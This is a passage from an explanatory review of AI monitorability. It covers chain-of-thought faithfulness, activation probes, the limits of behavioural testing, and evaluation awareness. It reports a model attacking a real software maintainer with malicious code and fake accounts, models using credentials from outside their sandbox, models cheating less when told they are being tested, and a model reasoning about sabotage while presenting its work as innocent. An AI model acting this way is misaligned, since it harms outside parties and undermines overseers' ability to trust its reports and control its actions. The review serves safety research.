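Angdembay and colleagues found this reversal in real data from FaithCoT-Bench, a collection of four models' reasoning texts that people had labelled as faithful or unfaithful. Among texts with right answers, the average step-removal score was 0.230 for faithful reasoning and 0.405 for unfaithful. The score had an AUROC of 0.349, well below chance, when used as intended across right and wrong answers.

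As in the example, the researchers' explanation is that the score measures how strongly an answer depends on the written reasoning, and that a model depends on this reasoning less when it can solve the problem. The score also fell below the chance level of 0.5 in their hint experiment, with an AUROC of 0.389 for Llama and 0.251 for Qwen. This supports their explanation less than it may appear to, because they chose problems the models could solve for the faithful group and problems the models had failed for the other group.

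### Unfaithful reasoning behind wrong answers

Most of the reasoning that people labelled unfaithful in FaithCoT-Bench led to wrong answers:

| | Faithful | Unfaithful | Share unfaithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 682 | 107 | 14% |
| Wrong answers | 281 | 233 | 45% |

Wrong answers accounted for 233 of the 340 unfaithful texts, or 69%. A detector that merely picked out wrong answers would therefore seem to detect unfaithfulness. On the texts with complete data, knowing whether the answer was wrong gave an AUROC of 0.696, which none of the automatic measures beat. (An operator could not use this in practice without already knowing the right answers.)

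Angdembay and colleagues removed this effect by testing right and wrong answers separately. On right answers, the better automatic measures had AUROCs of 0.63 to 0.67, though two of them reached that range only after the researchers reversed the direction of the score. On wrong answers, none was detectably better than chance, but the samples were too small to rule out a modest effect.

A language model judge, GPT-4o-mini, read the question and the reasoning and did better, with an overall AUROC of 0.782. Its AUROC was 0.830 on right answers but only 0.679 on wrong ones, so an auditor who relied on the overall figure would overestimate how well the judge works on wrong answers. The researchers tested only one judge with one prompt, and a current model might do better.

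Activations contained some information that the judge missed. On Llama's wrong answers, a linear probe separated faithful from unfaithful reasoning with an AUROC of 0.67. Its scores were almost uncorrelated with the judge's, and combining the two worked slightly better than the judge alone. But a probe trained on wrong answers did not work on right ones, or vice versa, so a single probe would not cover both.

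The human labels may be unreliable. The annotators probably knew which answers were wrong and may have been quicker to label the reasoning for those answers unfaithful. They also had to judge from the text because they could not see the model's computation. The 69% figure therefore partly reflects how people label reasoning, and it may not hold for other models or tasks.

Developers who want more training data for a detector might ask a model to justify a given answer and label the resulting text as unfaithful. Angdembay and colleagues tried this with seven models, and probes could recognise these texts in every one. But these probes gave no reliable signal on the human-labelled texts. Probes trained on texts that followed hints did work on some of the human-labelled cases, depending on the model and the source of the problems.

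### Comparing the text with activations

Even when a model's reasoning supports its answer, the activations may contain the answer long before the text does. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, looked for this delay in DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B. They cut each chain of thought off at many points and tried to predict the model's final answer in three ways:

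- A probe read the activations up to that point. An ordinary linear probe on one token did little better than chance, so they used one that learns which tokens to give the most weight.
- The researchers made the model choose an option immediately.
- Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the text and named the answer it had reached, or replied "N/A" if it had not reached one.

The questions came from two multiple-choice tests. MMLU-Redux covers 57 subjects and mostly requires recall, while GPQA-Diamond has 198 graduate-level science questions that require several steps of reasoning. On MMLU-Redux, the probe and the forced answers were highly accurate from the start, but the text monitor reached similar accuracy only later. On GPQA-Diamond, all three started at around chance and improved as the reasoning progressed.

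Boppana and colleagues measured the difference by comparing how steeply the accuracy of each method rose. If the probe's accuracy goes from 85% to 95% over the course of the reasoning while the monitor's goes from 20% to 95%, the slopes differ a lot. If both rise from 30% to 80% at the same pace, the difference is zero. These were the average differences in slope:

| Model and test | Probe and monitor | Forced answer and monitor |
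|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS 120B, MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS 120B, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

On the hard questions, the difference almost disappeared for DeepSeek-R1 but fell only by about half for GPT-OSS 120B. The text can therefore lag behind the activations even on a hard test.

The researchers call reasoning *performative* when it continues without revealing an answer that the activations already contain. In one example, DeepSeek-R1 had to choose the meaning of the term "New World Order" from four options. Before any reasoning, the probe gave the model's eventual answer a probability of over 90%. The model then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, but the probe's confidence did not change.

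In another case, the text and activations changed together. A question about code has different answers in Python 2 and Python 3. DeepSeek-R1 was reasoning toward the Python 2 answer until step 38, when it wrote that the versions differ. The probe's prediction then switched too.

Changes of direction in the text were a sign of real uncertainty. DeepSeek-R1's reasoning on MMLU contained 0.020 reconsiderations, realisations or reversals per step when the probe was at least 90% confident throughout, compared with 0.045 otherwise. But the researchers found no consistent order in which the text and the probe changed, so a monitor cannot use a phrase such as "wait" to tell when the answer changed.

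The text monitor's instructions also discouraged it from working out the answer itself, although it could probably have answered many of the easy questions. The large difference on MMLU therefore shows that the text had not yet stated a conclusion, not that anything in it was false.

### When the answer settles

Forcing a model to answer after each sentence of its reasoning can show roughly when its answer stops changing. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues did this in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) with three open models on mathematics, logic and science problems. They kept only problems where reasoning helped, which excluded any the model could solve without it.

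A single sentence often accounted for most of the change in confidence. In GPT-OSS 20B, a smaller version of OpenAI's open model, the largest jump in confidence was typically 4.6 times the second-largest. The researchers call the point of this jump the *commitment boundary*. It came after 43% to 68% of the reasoning tokens for GPT-OSS 20B, depending on the test, but after only 13% to 23% for Google's Gemma 4 26B. In this study, the boundary's position depended more on the model than on the difficulty of the task, while Boppana and colleagues found that difficulty had a strong effect.

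To test whether the later text mattered, Scalena and colleagues changed some of the numbers in GPT-OSS 20B's solutions to competition mathematics problems.

| Share of numbers changed | Same answer after changes before the boundary | Same answer after changes past the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

The early reasoning clearly mattered more, but the comparison favours that result because the researchers left the early reasoning intact when they changed the later numbers, and removed everything after the boundary when they changed the early ones. The later text still had some effect, since changing half of its numbers altered 28% of the answers.

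Much of the text after the boundary consists of doubts and checks. A check that finds no mistake leaves the answer unchanged, so an unchanged answer is weak evidence that the checking was only for show. Scalena and colleagues acknowledge that the later text may have other uses, such as adjusting the model's confidence or preparing for a follow-up question.

In some models, a probe can predict the answer before the reasoning begins. Cox and colleagues tested five small models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families on yes-or-no questions, such as whether a sentence about a historical event contains an anachronism. Probes that used activations from just before the reasoning had AUROCs of at least 0.988 for anachronisms and 0.993 for questions about social behaviour. AUROCs were lower on logic puzzles, where written reasoning helped most, ranging from 0.688 to 0.878.

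They then tested whether this information affected the answer. They took the average difference between the activations that preceded "yes" and "no" answers and added it to the activations while the model wrote. This technique, called *steering*, changed answers more often than equally large changes in unrelated directions. It also changed the reasoning. In one case, the reasoning for the new answer included the false claim that the footballer Lionel Messi is a basketball player.

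Steering continued while the model wrote its final answer, so some of the effect may have come from pushing it directly towards "yes" or "no". Reasoning could also change the early answer. When the researchers replaced the model's reasoning with misleading reasoning, 52% to 78% of answers to the anachronism questions changed.

All five models predate the training that produces today's reasoning models, so Cox and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-OSS 20B, which has had such training. Its answers were considerably harder to predict before it reasoned, except on anachronisms, where the AUROC was still above 0.9. Steering had a negligible effect compared with steering in unrelated directions. They suggest that reasoning models work out more of the answer in the text itself.

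The difference may depend on the kind of decision. *Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) studied whether a model would use a software tool, such as a weather service, or reply without one. Probes predicted this choice before any reasoning, with AUROCs above 0.9 in two small reasoning models, and also predicted it strongly in GPT-OSS 20B. The same model's choice of action can therefore be largely predictable from the start even when its answers to logic puzzles are not.

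When steering changed these decisions, the reasoning often changed to fit the new decision. A user asked one model to play the song "Baby Shark", but the model's only tool controlled the volume. The model normally explained that it could not play music. When steered towards using a tool, it reasoned its way to setting the volume to 100.

### Early commitment and ordinary knowledge

Reasoning written after a model's answer has settled can still be faithful, as Lanham and colleagues point out, so being able to predict the answer early does not prove that the reasoning is unfaithful. A doctor, for example, may recognise shingles at a glance and then write down the features of the rash that support the diagnosis. The notes are faithful if those features are what the doctor recognised.

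A probe's early prediction may also reflect the question more than a decision by the model. If someone asks for a song and the only tool controls the volume, a probe can detect the mismatch and predict that the model will not use the tool. Cox and colleagues think their probes detect general concepts of this kind, such as "impossible" for the anachronism questions, rather than a stored answer.

Settling on an answer early can also be sensible. Working out a familiar fact from scratch wastes computation, and a model that is confident for good reason should not abandon a correct answer because of an error in its written reasoning. But when the early answer is wrong, the model may produce false claims to support it.

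The argument that early commitment is unfaithful is strongest when the text misdescribes how the model reached its answer. "I need to recall the term" is misleading if the answer is already available, and three passes through the options may make a reader think the model compared them carefully. Similarly, the forecasting model studied by Sarfati and colleagues stated nearly the same confidence with or without its reasoning. Boppana and colleagues attribute performative reasoning to training that rewards right answers but does little to encourage prompt conclusions. This explanation doesn't require any intention to mislead.

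For an operator, what caused the answer matters more than when the model settled on it. A doctor's notes that cite the rash can still be a good explanation of the diagnosis if changing the rash would change the diagnosis, even if changing the notes would not. If a model recommends a different hotel when the commission is removed, failing to mention the commission is a serious omission, whether the model chose the hotel before or during its reasoning.

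### When a task requires written steps

The case for reading a model's reasoning is strongest for tasks that the model cannot do without writing its reasoning out. A model has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many successive calculations it can do before producing a token. To go further, it can write down an intermediate result and use it as input for later tokens. On such a task, the text that a monitor reads contains part of the calculation that leads to the answer.

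Emmons, Jenner and colleagues (2025) state their argument in the title of their paper, *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, took a similar position in its 2025 post *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"*.

Lanham and colleagues found that answers depended most on the written reasoning for algebra, where reasoning also improved accuracy most. On GPQA-Diamond, DeepSeek-R1's answer could be predicted from its text about as early as from its activations. In GPT-OSS 20B, changing at least half of the numbers in the early reasoning usually changed the answer. Many of that model's solutions also included a confident guess that it later revised.

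This matters for safety because some kinds of misbehaviour require more reasoning than others. Favouring a hotel that pays a commission requires no written steps, so a model can easily leave it out of its reasoning. Altering a year of accounts so that every total still balances would require many intermediate results, and if the model had to write them down, a monitor would have much more evidence to find. The hint tests mostly resemble the hotel case, so their low disclosure rates may be a poor guide to whether written reasoning would reveal complicated schemes.

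But the text a model needs to reach its answer is not always complete or readable. A model may need to write out a calculation but not its reason for doing it. Young also cites work by Roger and Greenblatt showing that models can encode reasoning in text that humans would not understand. Lanham and colleagues found no sign of this in their 2023 rewording test, but they tested one model, which was trained very differently from today's models.

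As models improve, they also need written steps for fewer tasks. OpenAI found that better text predictors can reason more without writing, which suggests that a monitor could lose access to written reasoning it once relied on. In December 2026, the AI Security Institute reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues) that many of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than it had expected.

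## What tests of behaviour can and cannot establish

Even if a model's written reasoning becomes less informative, developers can still judge the model by what it does. A *behavioural evaluation* tests a model only by giving it inputs and judging its outputs, which for an AI agent include its actions.

Suppose a company wants an AI agent to pay its suppliers, and company rules forbid paying an invoice that no manager has approved. The company first tries the agent on 1,000 test invoices. It might use the results to support any of three claims:

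| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| The agent paid an unapproved invoice in this test | A record of the payment |
| The agent will rarely pay one in use | Results from a fair sample of the invoices it will meet in use |
| The agent has no disposition to pay one | Grounds for expecting the same conduct in every situation, including situations nobody has tested |

A *disposition* is a tendency to act in a certain way under certain conditions, even if those conditions have never arisen. A single bad payment proves the first claim and disproves the third. If all 1,000 tests go well, the company has some evidence for the second claim and can use statistics to calculate how much.

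### How much 1,000 clean tests prove

If the agent's true failure rate is *p* and the tests are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in 1,000 tests is (1 − *p*)^1000. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^1000 = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) ≈ 0.003

An agent that failed more than 0.3% of the time would very probably fail at least once in 1,000 tests. Dividing 3 by the number of tests gives a quick approximation of this threshold.

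| Tests without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this allows in 10 million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 300,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 3,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 10 |

The true number of failures could be zero, but 1,000 clean tests can't rule out 30,000 failures. That may be acceptable if the failure is a harmless mistake, but if it is an action that could ruin the company, even the result in the last row of the table might not be acceptable.

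The bound also depends on how the company ran and checked its tests. If it tried 20 invoices 50 times each, and the agent's behaviour depends mainly on the invoice, the company has closer to 20 independent tests than 1,000, and the upper bound is about 14%. With 1,000 independent tests, the bound doubles from 0.3% to 0.6% if the person checking the payments notices only half of the bad ones.

The most important assumption is that the test invoices resemble the real ones. Suppose 2% of real invoices are in a foreign currency, the tests included none of these, and the agent always pays them without approval. It would pass every test and then make 200,000 unapproved payments in 10 million invoices. Adding more test invoices in pounds would tighten the calculated bound without revealing the problem.

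### When behaviour depends on being tested

A developer who knows about foreign invoices can add some to the tests. It is harder to correct for a difference that comes from the testing itself. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, sets out the problem as an argument with three premises:

1. Testing is finite, so it covers only some of the situations a model could meet.
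2. A model's behaviour can depend on cues that are more common in tests than in use.
3. Two models can therefore behave identically in every tested situation and differently elsewhere.

If these hold, no behavioural test confined to those situations can tell which of the two models the developer has.

In the paper's formal version, a *policy* gives the probability of each action in each situation. A model shows *evaluation awareness* if its policy depends on some signal *Z* that carries information about whether a test is under way. The signal might be an unusual supplier name or the layout of a prompt. The definition doesn't require the model to understand that it is being tested, so a model that merely relies on a quirk of the test format also meets it.

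Two policies are *indistinguishable* under a set of tests if every possible record of the tests has the same probability under both. This is true if both policies respond in the same way throughout the tests. The probability of a record depends on what the tester does and how the policy responds at each step, and the tester follows the same procedure for both. Any score calculated from the record therefore also has the same probability under both.

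A simulation by Santos-Grueiro shows how much an agent's behaviour in tests can differ from its later behaviour. One simulated agent always crossed a grid by a safe route around lava. Another took the safe route when it detected many guardrails and a risky shortcut otherwise. Every test layout had guardrails, but only half of the later layouts did. Across 100,000 runs in each condition, the first agent failed 0.009% of the tests and the second failed 0.008%. On the later layouts, the first failed 0.024% of the time and the second 48.4%.

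### How strong each premise is

Every real test is finite, so the first premise is true, but it proves little on its own. Opinion polls are also finite, and they work when the sample is representative.

Santos-Grueiro supports the second with a small experiment on Llama-3.2-3B. He trained the model on about 1,500 examples to output a "refuse" label when its instructions announced an evaluation and a "comply" label when they announced ordinary use. The labels were only symbols, so the model never had to produce anything harmful. On new requests with the same two announcements, it chose the intended label every time.

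The switch depended heavily on the wording of the announcements, however. When Santos-Grueiro reworded them, only 459 of 2,880 outputs (15.9%) had the intended label. Two thirds contained no valid label, and nearly all the rest were refusals, whichever setting the announcement described. A tester who reworded the test notice would soon have seen that something was odd. The experiment shows that a small model can learn to behave differently under test, but Santos-Grueiro trained it to do so, so the result doesn't show how often ordinary training has this effect.

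The conclusion depends mostly on the third premise, that two such policies exist. If they do, the conclusion follows almost by definition, even if no cue marks a test. A cue explains how a model could behave differently in use even when the task is the same. For example, a developer can match the mix of invoices perfectly and still leave a made-up supplier name in every test, which could distinguish the tests from real use.

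The premise also doesn't establish how probable the second policy is. Countless policies would pass every test and then misbehave on a particular date, but nobody has reason to expect training to produce one. Santos-Grueiro acknowledges that compliant behaviour doesn't imply deception and that tests remain useful for finding faults. His argument means that a clean result can't prove the third claim, but it doesn't make that claim improbable.

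He also derives a limit on how far behaviour can differ. If *I* is the information that a model's inputs carry about whether it is in a test (sometimes called *regime leakage*), then:

largest difference in the probability of any behaviour ≤ √(2*I*)

If nothing distinguishes tests from use, *I* is zero and the model cannot behave differently in the two. A cue that identifies tests correctly 60% of the time, when guessing would give 50%, has an *I* of about 0.02, which permits a difference of up to 20 percentage points. Even a cue that is right 51% of the time permits a difference of up to 2 points. With this cue, a model that never failed a test could fail in up to 2% of uses, nearly seven times the 0.3% bound from 1,000 clean tests. These figures are upper limits, since a model may ignore the cue entirely.

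Removing every cue is difficult. The AI Security Institute (AISI) ran an AI agent called OpenClaw inside a sandbox, an isolated environment for testing software. Despite AISI's countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name and worked out who one of the human operators was.

### Why Claude Mythos 5.2 does better in tests

These points are hard to apply to a real result, such as the large fall in misconduct between two of Anthropic's models. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes tests in which Anthropic deliberately weakened a sandbox. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, compared with 3.1% for its successor, Mythos 5.2, and 3.3% for Opus 5.5, another recent model.

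But Mythos 5.2 also voiced suspicion that it was being tested, and did so more often than other recent Claude models. In the tests behind AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a pre-release version considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

Anthropic may have trained Mythos 5.2 to respect limits in use as well as in tests, or the model may behave well mainly when it suspects a test. The second explanation is arithmetically possible. Suppose a model broke the rules in 39% of scenarios where it didn't suspect a test and in none where it did. If it suspected a test in 92% of scenarios, its overall rate would be 0.08 × 39%, or 3.1%. A model as badly behaved as Mythos 5 could therefore get Mythos 5.2's score just by suspecting tests more often.

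This doesn't show that the second reading is true. The 96% comes from different tests, and a model can mention the possibility of a test without acting differently. Opus 5.5 also scored about as well as Mythos 5.2 while voicing less suspicion, which is mild evidence that suspicion doesn't explain the whole improvement.

Santos-Grueiro defines evaluation awareness by whether behaviour depends on the cue, which counting suspicious remarks doesn't measure. Anthropic has tried to get closer to measuring this. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that an investigator with tools for reading the model's internal state reviewed transcripts of automated audits, and a judge then scored each from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that an internal sense of being tested was connected to a specific choice. Mythos 5.2 scored at least 6 in 43% of transcripts,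 compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. But cheema objects that Anthropic offers little estimate of how much these choices changed the model's conduct, or in which direction. Without one, readers can't tell how far to adjust the 3.1%.

The most direct way to find out is to keep the task the same and change only the cue. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports such a test on Fable 5.2, the version of the same model that Anthropic offers to the public. The task was a trap with an obvious opportunity to cheat. In some runs, the prompt began with an added line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour.

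| Model | Cheated without the added line | Cheated with it |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

The results suggest both readings are partly right. Fable 5.2 cheated less than Fable 5.1 even without the line, which may reflect better training. But the line made a much larger difference to Fable 5.2, so its behaviour in this task depended on the cue. The experiment took a couple of days and used one environment, and peralice calls the findings very tentative. Fable 5.2 may also have treated some of the runs without the line as possible tests.

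Judging the runs was also difficult. The model's descriptions of its solutions gave different numbers from those in its code, so the graders at first seemed to be flagging honest work by mistake. Reading only the descriptions would have made the cheating rate look even lower.

### What Mythos 5 did and what it said when asked

The difference between asking a model about an action and giving it the chance to act became important after an incident in July 2026. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a routine evaluation of hacking ability in which agents acted against real people and organisations. In the worst case, Mythos 5 had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. It submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. AISI (2026) found that the attempt caused no real-world harm.

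Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, Mythos 5 took actions beyond its task that affected real people or organisations. AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, and the safeguards that normally limit hacking were off.

During the attack the model described its targets as simulated. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested whether better information would have stopped the attack. When an agent's record of a long task no longer fits in its input, software replaces the record with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They either let the model carry on, with a simulator supplying the results of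 its actions, or asked it about the maintainer.

With about four additions, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would be harmful and outside the task. With all 16, it still attacked in every run. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

Six of the seven models in this part of the study often attacked in circumstances where, when asked directly, they answered that an attack would harm real people. A test consisting only of questions would have missed this failure, while a test that let the models act would have caught it. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap between answers and actions was clear in just three of the models.

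Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that Mythos 5 engaged in motivated reasoning, favouring conclusions that allowed it to continue the task. For example, the model often inferred that the maintainer must be an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for Claude, but a human who used an AI coding assistant would have the same file. The researchers listed 15 types of clearly invalid argument, and every one they observed supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. If the errors had come only from confusion, some should have supported the opposite conclusion.

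That explanation still depends on what the models wrote, which may not reflect how they reached their decisions. Even if the explanation is wrong, the finding that the same model gave one answer and took the opposite action holds.

### Two models with the same score of zero

The researchers then built 100 simulated hacking exercises to find out how widespread the behaviour was. In each, the model could attack an outside party unrelated to its task. The table shows how often each of eight models tried to deliver malicious code, and the main explanation in its reasoning when it did not go through with an attack.

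| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason given for not doing so |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or outside the task |
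| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 have the same final score, but they probably wouldn't behave alike if attacks became easier. GPT-5.5 sometimes prepared an attack and mostly stopped because it expected the attack to fail. Opus 5.5 never developed one. Only records of the earlier steps show this difference, so a developer can sometimes learn a lot more from a model's behaviour by recording more of it.

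A score of zero is also less precise than it looks. Even if the 100 exercises were a random sample of possible situations, finding no attack in any of them would be consistent with attacks occurring in up to about 3% of situations. Running each exercise many times would barely lower that limit.

Mythos 5 raised the possibility that it was in an alignment evaluation in only 2% of runs, and later Anthropic models raised it much more often. The researchers therefore couldn't confidently credit the later models' lower attack rates to better training, because those models may have behaved better when they suspected a test. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about which explanation is right.

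Models might also behave worse in tests than in use if they suspect that the test environment is fake. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that the results of its actions were fabricated. If it believed this, it may have attacked where it otherwise wouldn't have, so its attack rate of 32% could overestimate how often it would attack in use. But Mythos 5 attacked a real maintainer while describing him as simulated, so an attack isn't safe to ignore just because the model believed its target was fake. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour in tests as important evidence even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

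Anyone who judges only a model's finished work will miss some misconduct. AISI separately tested whether models would continue sabotage that was already under way. In 65% of the cases in which Mythos Preview, an earlier model, continued it, the model reasoned about sabotage while presenting its work as innocent. The rate for two other Claude models was 5% to 8%.

### The "audit gap" and the call for internal evidence

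Governments increasingly want assurance about properties such as the absence of hidden objectives. In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) reviewed 21 laws, guidelines and voluntary frameworks. They argue that several of these presume evidence of such properties, and that behavioural tests cannot verify them.

Seth and Sankarapu place access to a model on a five-level scale. The lowest level is access to outputs alone, the next adds the developer's documents, and higher levels include parts of the model itself. For each law or guideline, the *audit gap* is the difference between the access needed to check its requirements and the access that independent evaluators can ordinarily get. California's SB-53, for example, requires companies to address catastrophic risks, and Seth and Sankarapu judge that checking companies' claims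 to have done so would take access that outside evaluators don't currently have. The gap is smaller for Singapore's AI Verify because many of its requirements break down into specific properties that outsiders can test.

They divide safety claims according to the evidence each needs:

| Claim | Is behavioural evidence enough? | Is internal evidence needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Bias or errors stay within a stated limit | Yes | No |
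| The model has a certain capability | Yes | No |
| The model has no hidden objective | No | Yes |
| The model does not deceive | No | Yes |

The first two rows concern what a model does or can do under stated conditions. The last two are claims that something is absent, which are harder to test because a model that hides an objective throughout a test produces the same record as a model without one.

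They propose limiting the weight that laws give to behavioural evidence and extending the voluntary agreements under which companies let outsiders test models before release. Evaluators would receive three kinds of evidence from inside the model. Linear probes would check the activations for signs of deception. *Activation patching*, which copies activations from one run into another, would test whether an internal state changes the output. Comparisons of the model before and after a stage of training would show what that stage changed.

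Two results give some reason for optimism. In a blind exercise, teams with tools for inspecting a model did much better at uncovering its hidden objective than a team without access to the data. In another study, probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers with a false-alarm rate of 1%.

Internal evidence may be needed to show that a model has no hidden objective, but the table's last column doesn't imply that such evidence is sufficient. Like a behavioural test, a probe can miss deception that is there, and it examines activations from only a finite number of situations. A model could contain a harmful rule that has no detectable effect inside the network until an untested condition arises. Seth and Sankarapu concede that methods for inspecting models aren't mature enough to supply the missing evidence alone. Their classification of laws also rests partly on their judgement of what evaluators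 can reasonably expect to see.

Internal evidence is more promising when a model distinguishes tests from use. To behave differently in the two, the model has to compute something that depends on which one it is in, and a probe might detect that computation even when the model acts correctly. Santos-Grueiro makes a similar case for internal access but does not claim that it would solve the problem.

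### The case for testing behaviour

None of these objections weakens a behavioural test that finds a violation. If the payment agent pays an unapproved invoice, the company can tell that the agent broke the rule without knowing its objectives. AISI's security team first noticed the July incident through unusual data transfers out of its systems, not through anything a model wrote. At that stage AISI was unsure how far the agent had understood that its actions were real, but it described the behaviour as "possible, sustained, and new", according to Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances*.

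A simple rule about actions can be harder to mislead than a monitor that reads a model's explanations. In a separate incident at Anthropic, Mythos 5 targeted real systems, and the company's monitor would probably have missed it because the model's faulty reasoning made the actions look justified. A rule that flagged any contact between a test system and an outside address wouldn't have depended on that reasoning.

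Developers can also make clean results stronger evidence by making tests more like real use. Real invoices, real software and ordinary instructions give a model fewer signs that it is being tested. Comparing the same task with and without a cue, as peralice did, can reveal that a model's behaviour depends on that particular cue. But more realistic tests are also riskier. AISI had allowed internet access to match the tools a real attacker would have, and Mythos 5 reached a real maintainer through it. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes tighter controls on internet access since then, and monitoring of tests as they run. The controls protect the public but may also give a model one more way to recognise a test.

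Sampling from actual use avoids much of this problem. If the company checks 1,000 randomly chosen payments from the agent's first month and finds no violation, the 0.3% bound applies to that month's payments, with no need to assume that tests resemble use. For a rule this clear, the company could instead have a program compare every payment with the list of approvals. Early use can also reveal what tests miss. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that Anthropic reviewed the model for 24 hours before using it widely inside the company, and that the most concerning behaviour appeared only afterwards, in monitored internal use.

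Searching large numbers of transcripts helps less when recognising a violation takes judgement. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million transcripts from the company's tests, training and other internal work. A first scan flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed those. The search found the four serious incidents that Anthropic already knew about and no others as severe. This is strong evidence that such incidents were rare in those transcripts, but only to the extent that the scan and Claude would have recognised one. An earlier search of 141,000 transcripts had overlooked another set with internet access, so it missed a January 2026 incident that Anthropic didn't find until August.

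Checking real use may uncover a violation only after it has done harm. It also can't reveal how a model would act in circumstances that haven't arisen yet, such as its first chance to switch off a monitor. For actions too harmful to allow even once, a company can limit what the agent is able to do. If the bank's software rejects any payment a manager hasn't approved, the company has much less need to prove that the agent would never attempt one.

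## What internal activations add to output confidence

Probes can predict many of a model's errors from its activations, but a probe is only worth installing if it detects errors that simpler signals miss. A model calculates its output probabilities from its final activations, so any information the probabilities contain about likely errors is also in the activations. A probe that predicts errors may therefore have learned only to reconstruct the model's output confidence, which anyone who can record activations can read directly without training a probe.

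Suppose a model gives 100 wrong answers. A confidence threshold flags 60 of them, and a probe also flags 60. If they are the same 60, the probe adds nothing. If the two sets of flags are unrelated, the probe also catches 60% of the 40 errors the threshold missed, or 24 more. The probe's detection rate is 60% in both cases, so it can't be used to distinguish them.

### Present, readable and absent from the output

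The claim that activations contain information about errors can mean three different things:

| Claim about the information | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| It is present in the activations | Some classifier, however complex, predicts errors from them |
| A simple probe can read it | A linear probe predicts errors on new inputs |
| The output does not already contain it | Adding the activations to the output-level signals improves the predictions |

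A model's activations nearly always contain the information needed to check its answer, so finding that information there proves little about what the model has worked out. If a model answers 398 to "17 × 24", its activations also encode the question, so a classifier that could multiply would get the correct answer, 408, by solving the problem itself. A linear probe can't do much calculation, so its success is better evidence that the model had already done the calculation.

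Testing whether the output already contains the information takes one subtraction:

added value = AUROC(output signals and activations) − AUROC(output signals alone)

How much internal activations add depends on which output signals they are compared with. A probe on the activations might detect failures much better than the top token's probability alone, but add nothing to a combination of that probability, the wording of the answer and the agreement between samples.

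Many studies only compare the probe's AUROC with that of confidence, which doesn't show whether the probe adds information. A probe can detect errors that confidence misses even if its AUROC is lower. A probe that has a higher AUROC than a crude confidence score may still add nothing to a better score.

### The claim that models encode more than they show

In 2023 Azaria and Mitchell trained a classifier on activations that could separate true statements from false ones. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, found that much depends on where in the answer a probe reads. In "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", the word that decides whether the answer is right is "Hartford". Earlier probes had mostly used the last token of the answer or of the question. Probes on the deciding word did better, as the AUROCs for two small models show:

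| Model and test | Best output-based signal | Probe on the last token | Probe on the deciding word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, trivia | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| Mistral-7B, pronouns | 0.59 | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| Mistral-7B, mathematics | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.92 |
| Llama-3-8B, trivia | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Llama-3-8B, pronouns | 0.63 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Llama-3-8B, mathematics | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.95 |

The output-based signals were token probabilities, the logits they are computed from, and the model's own estimate of how likely its answer was to be true. Only the probes were trained on labelled errors.

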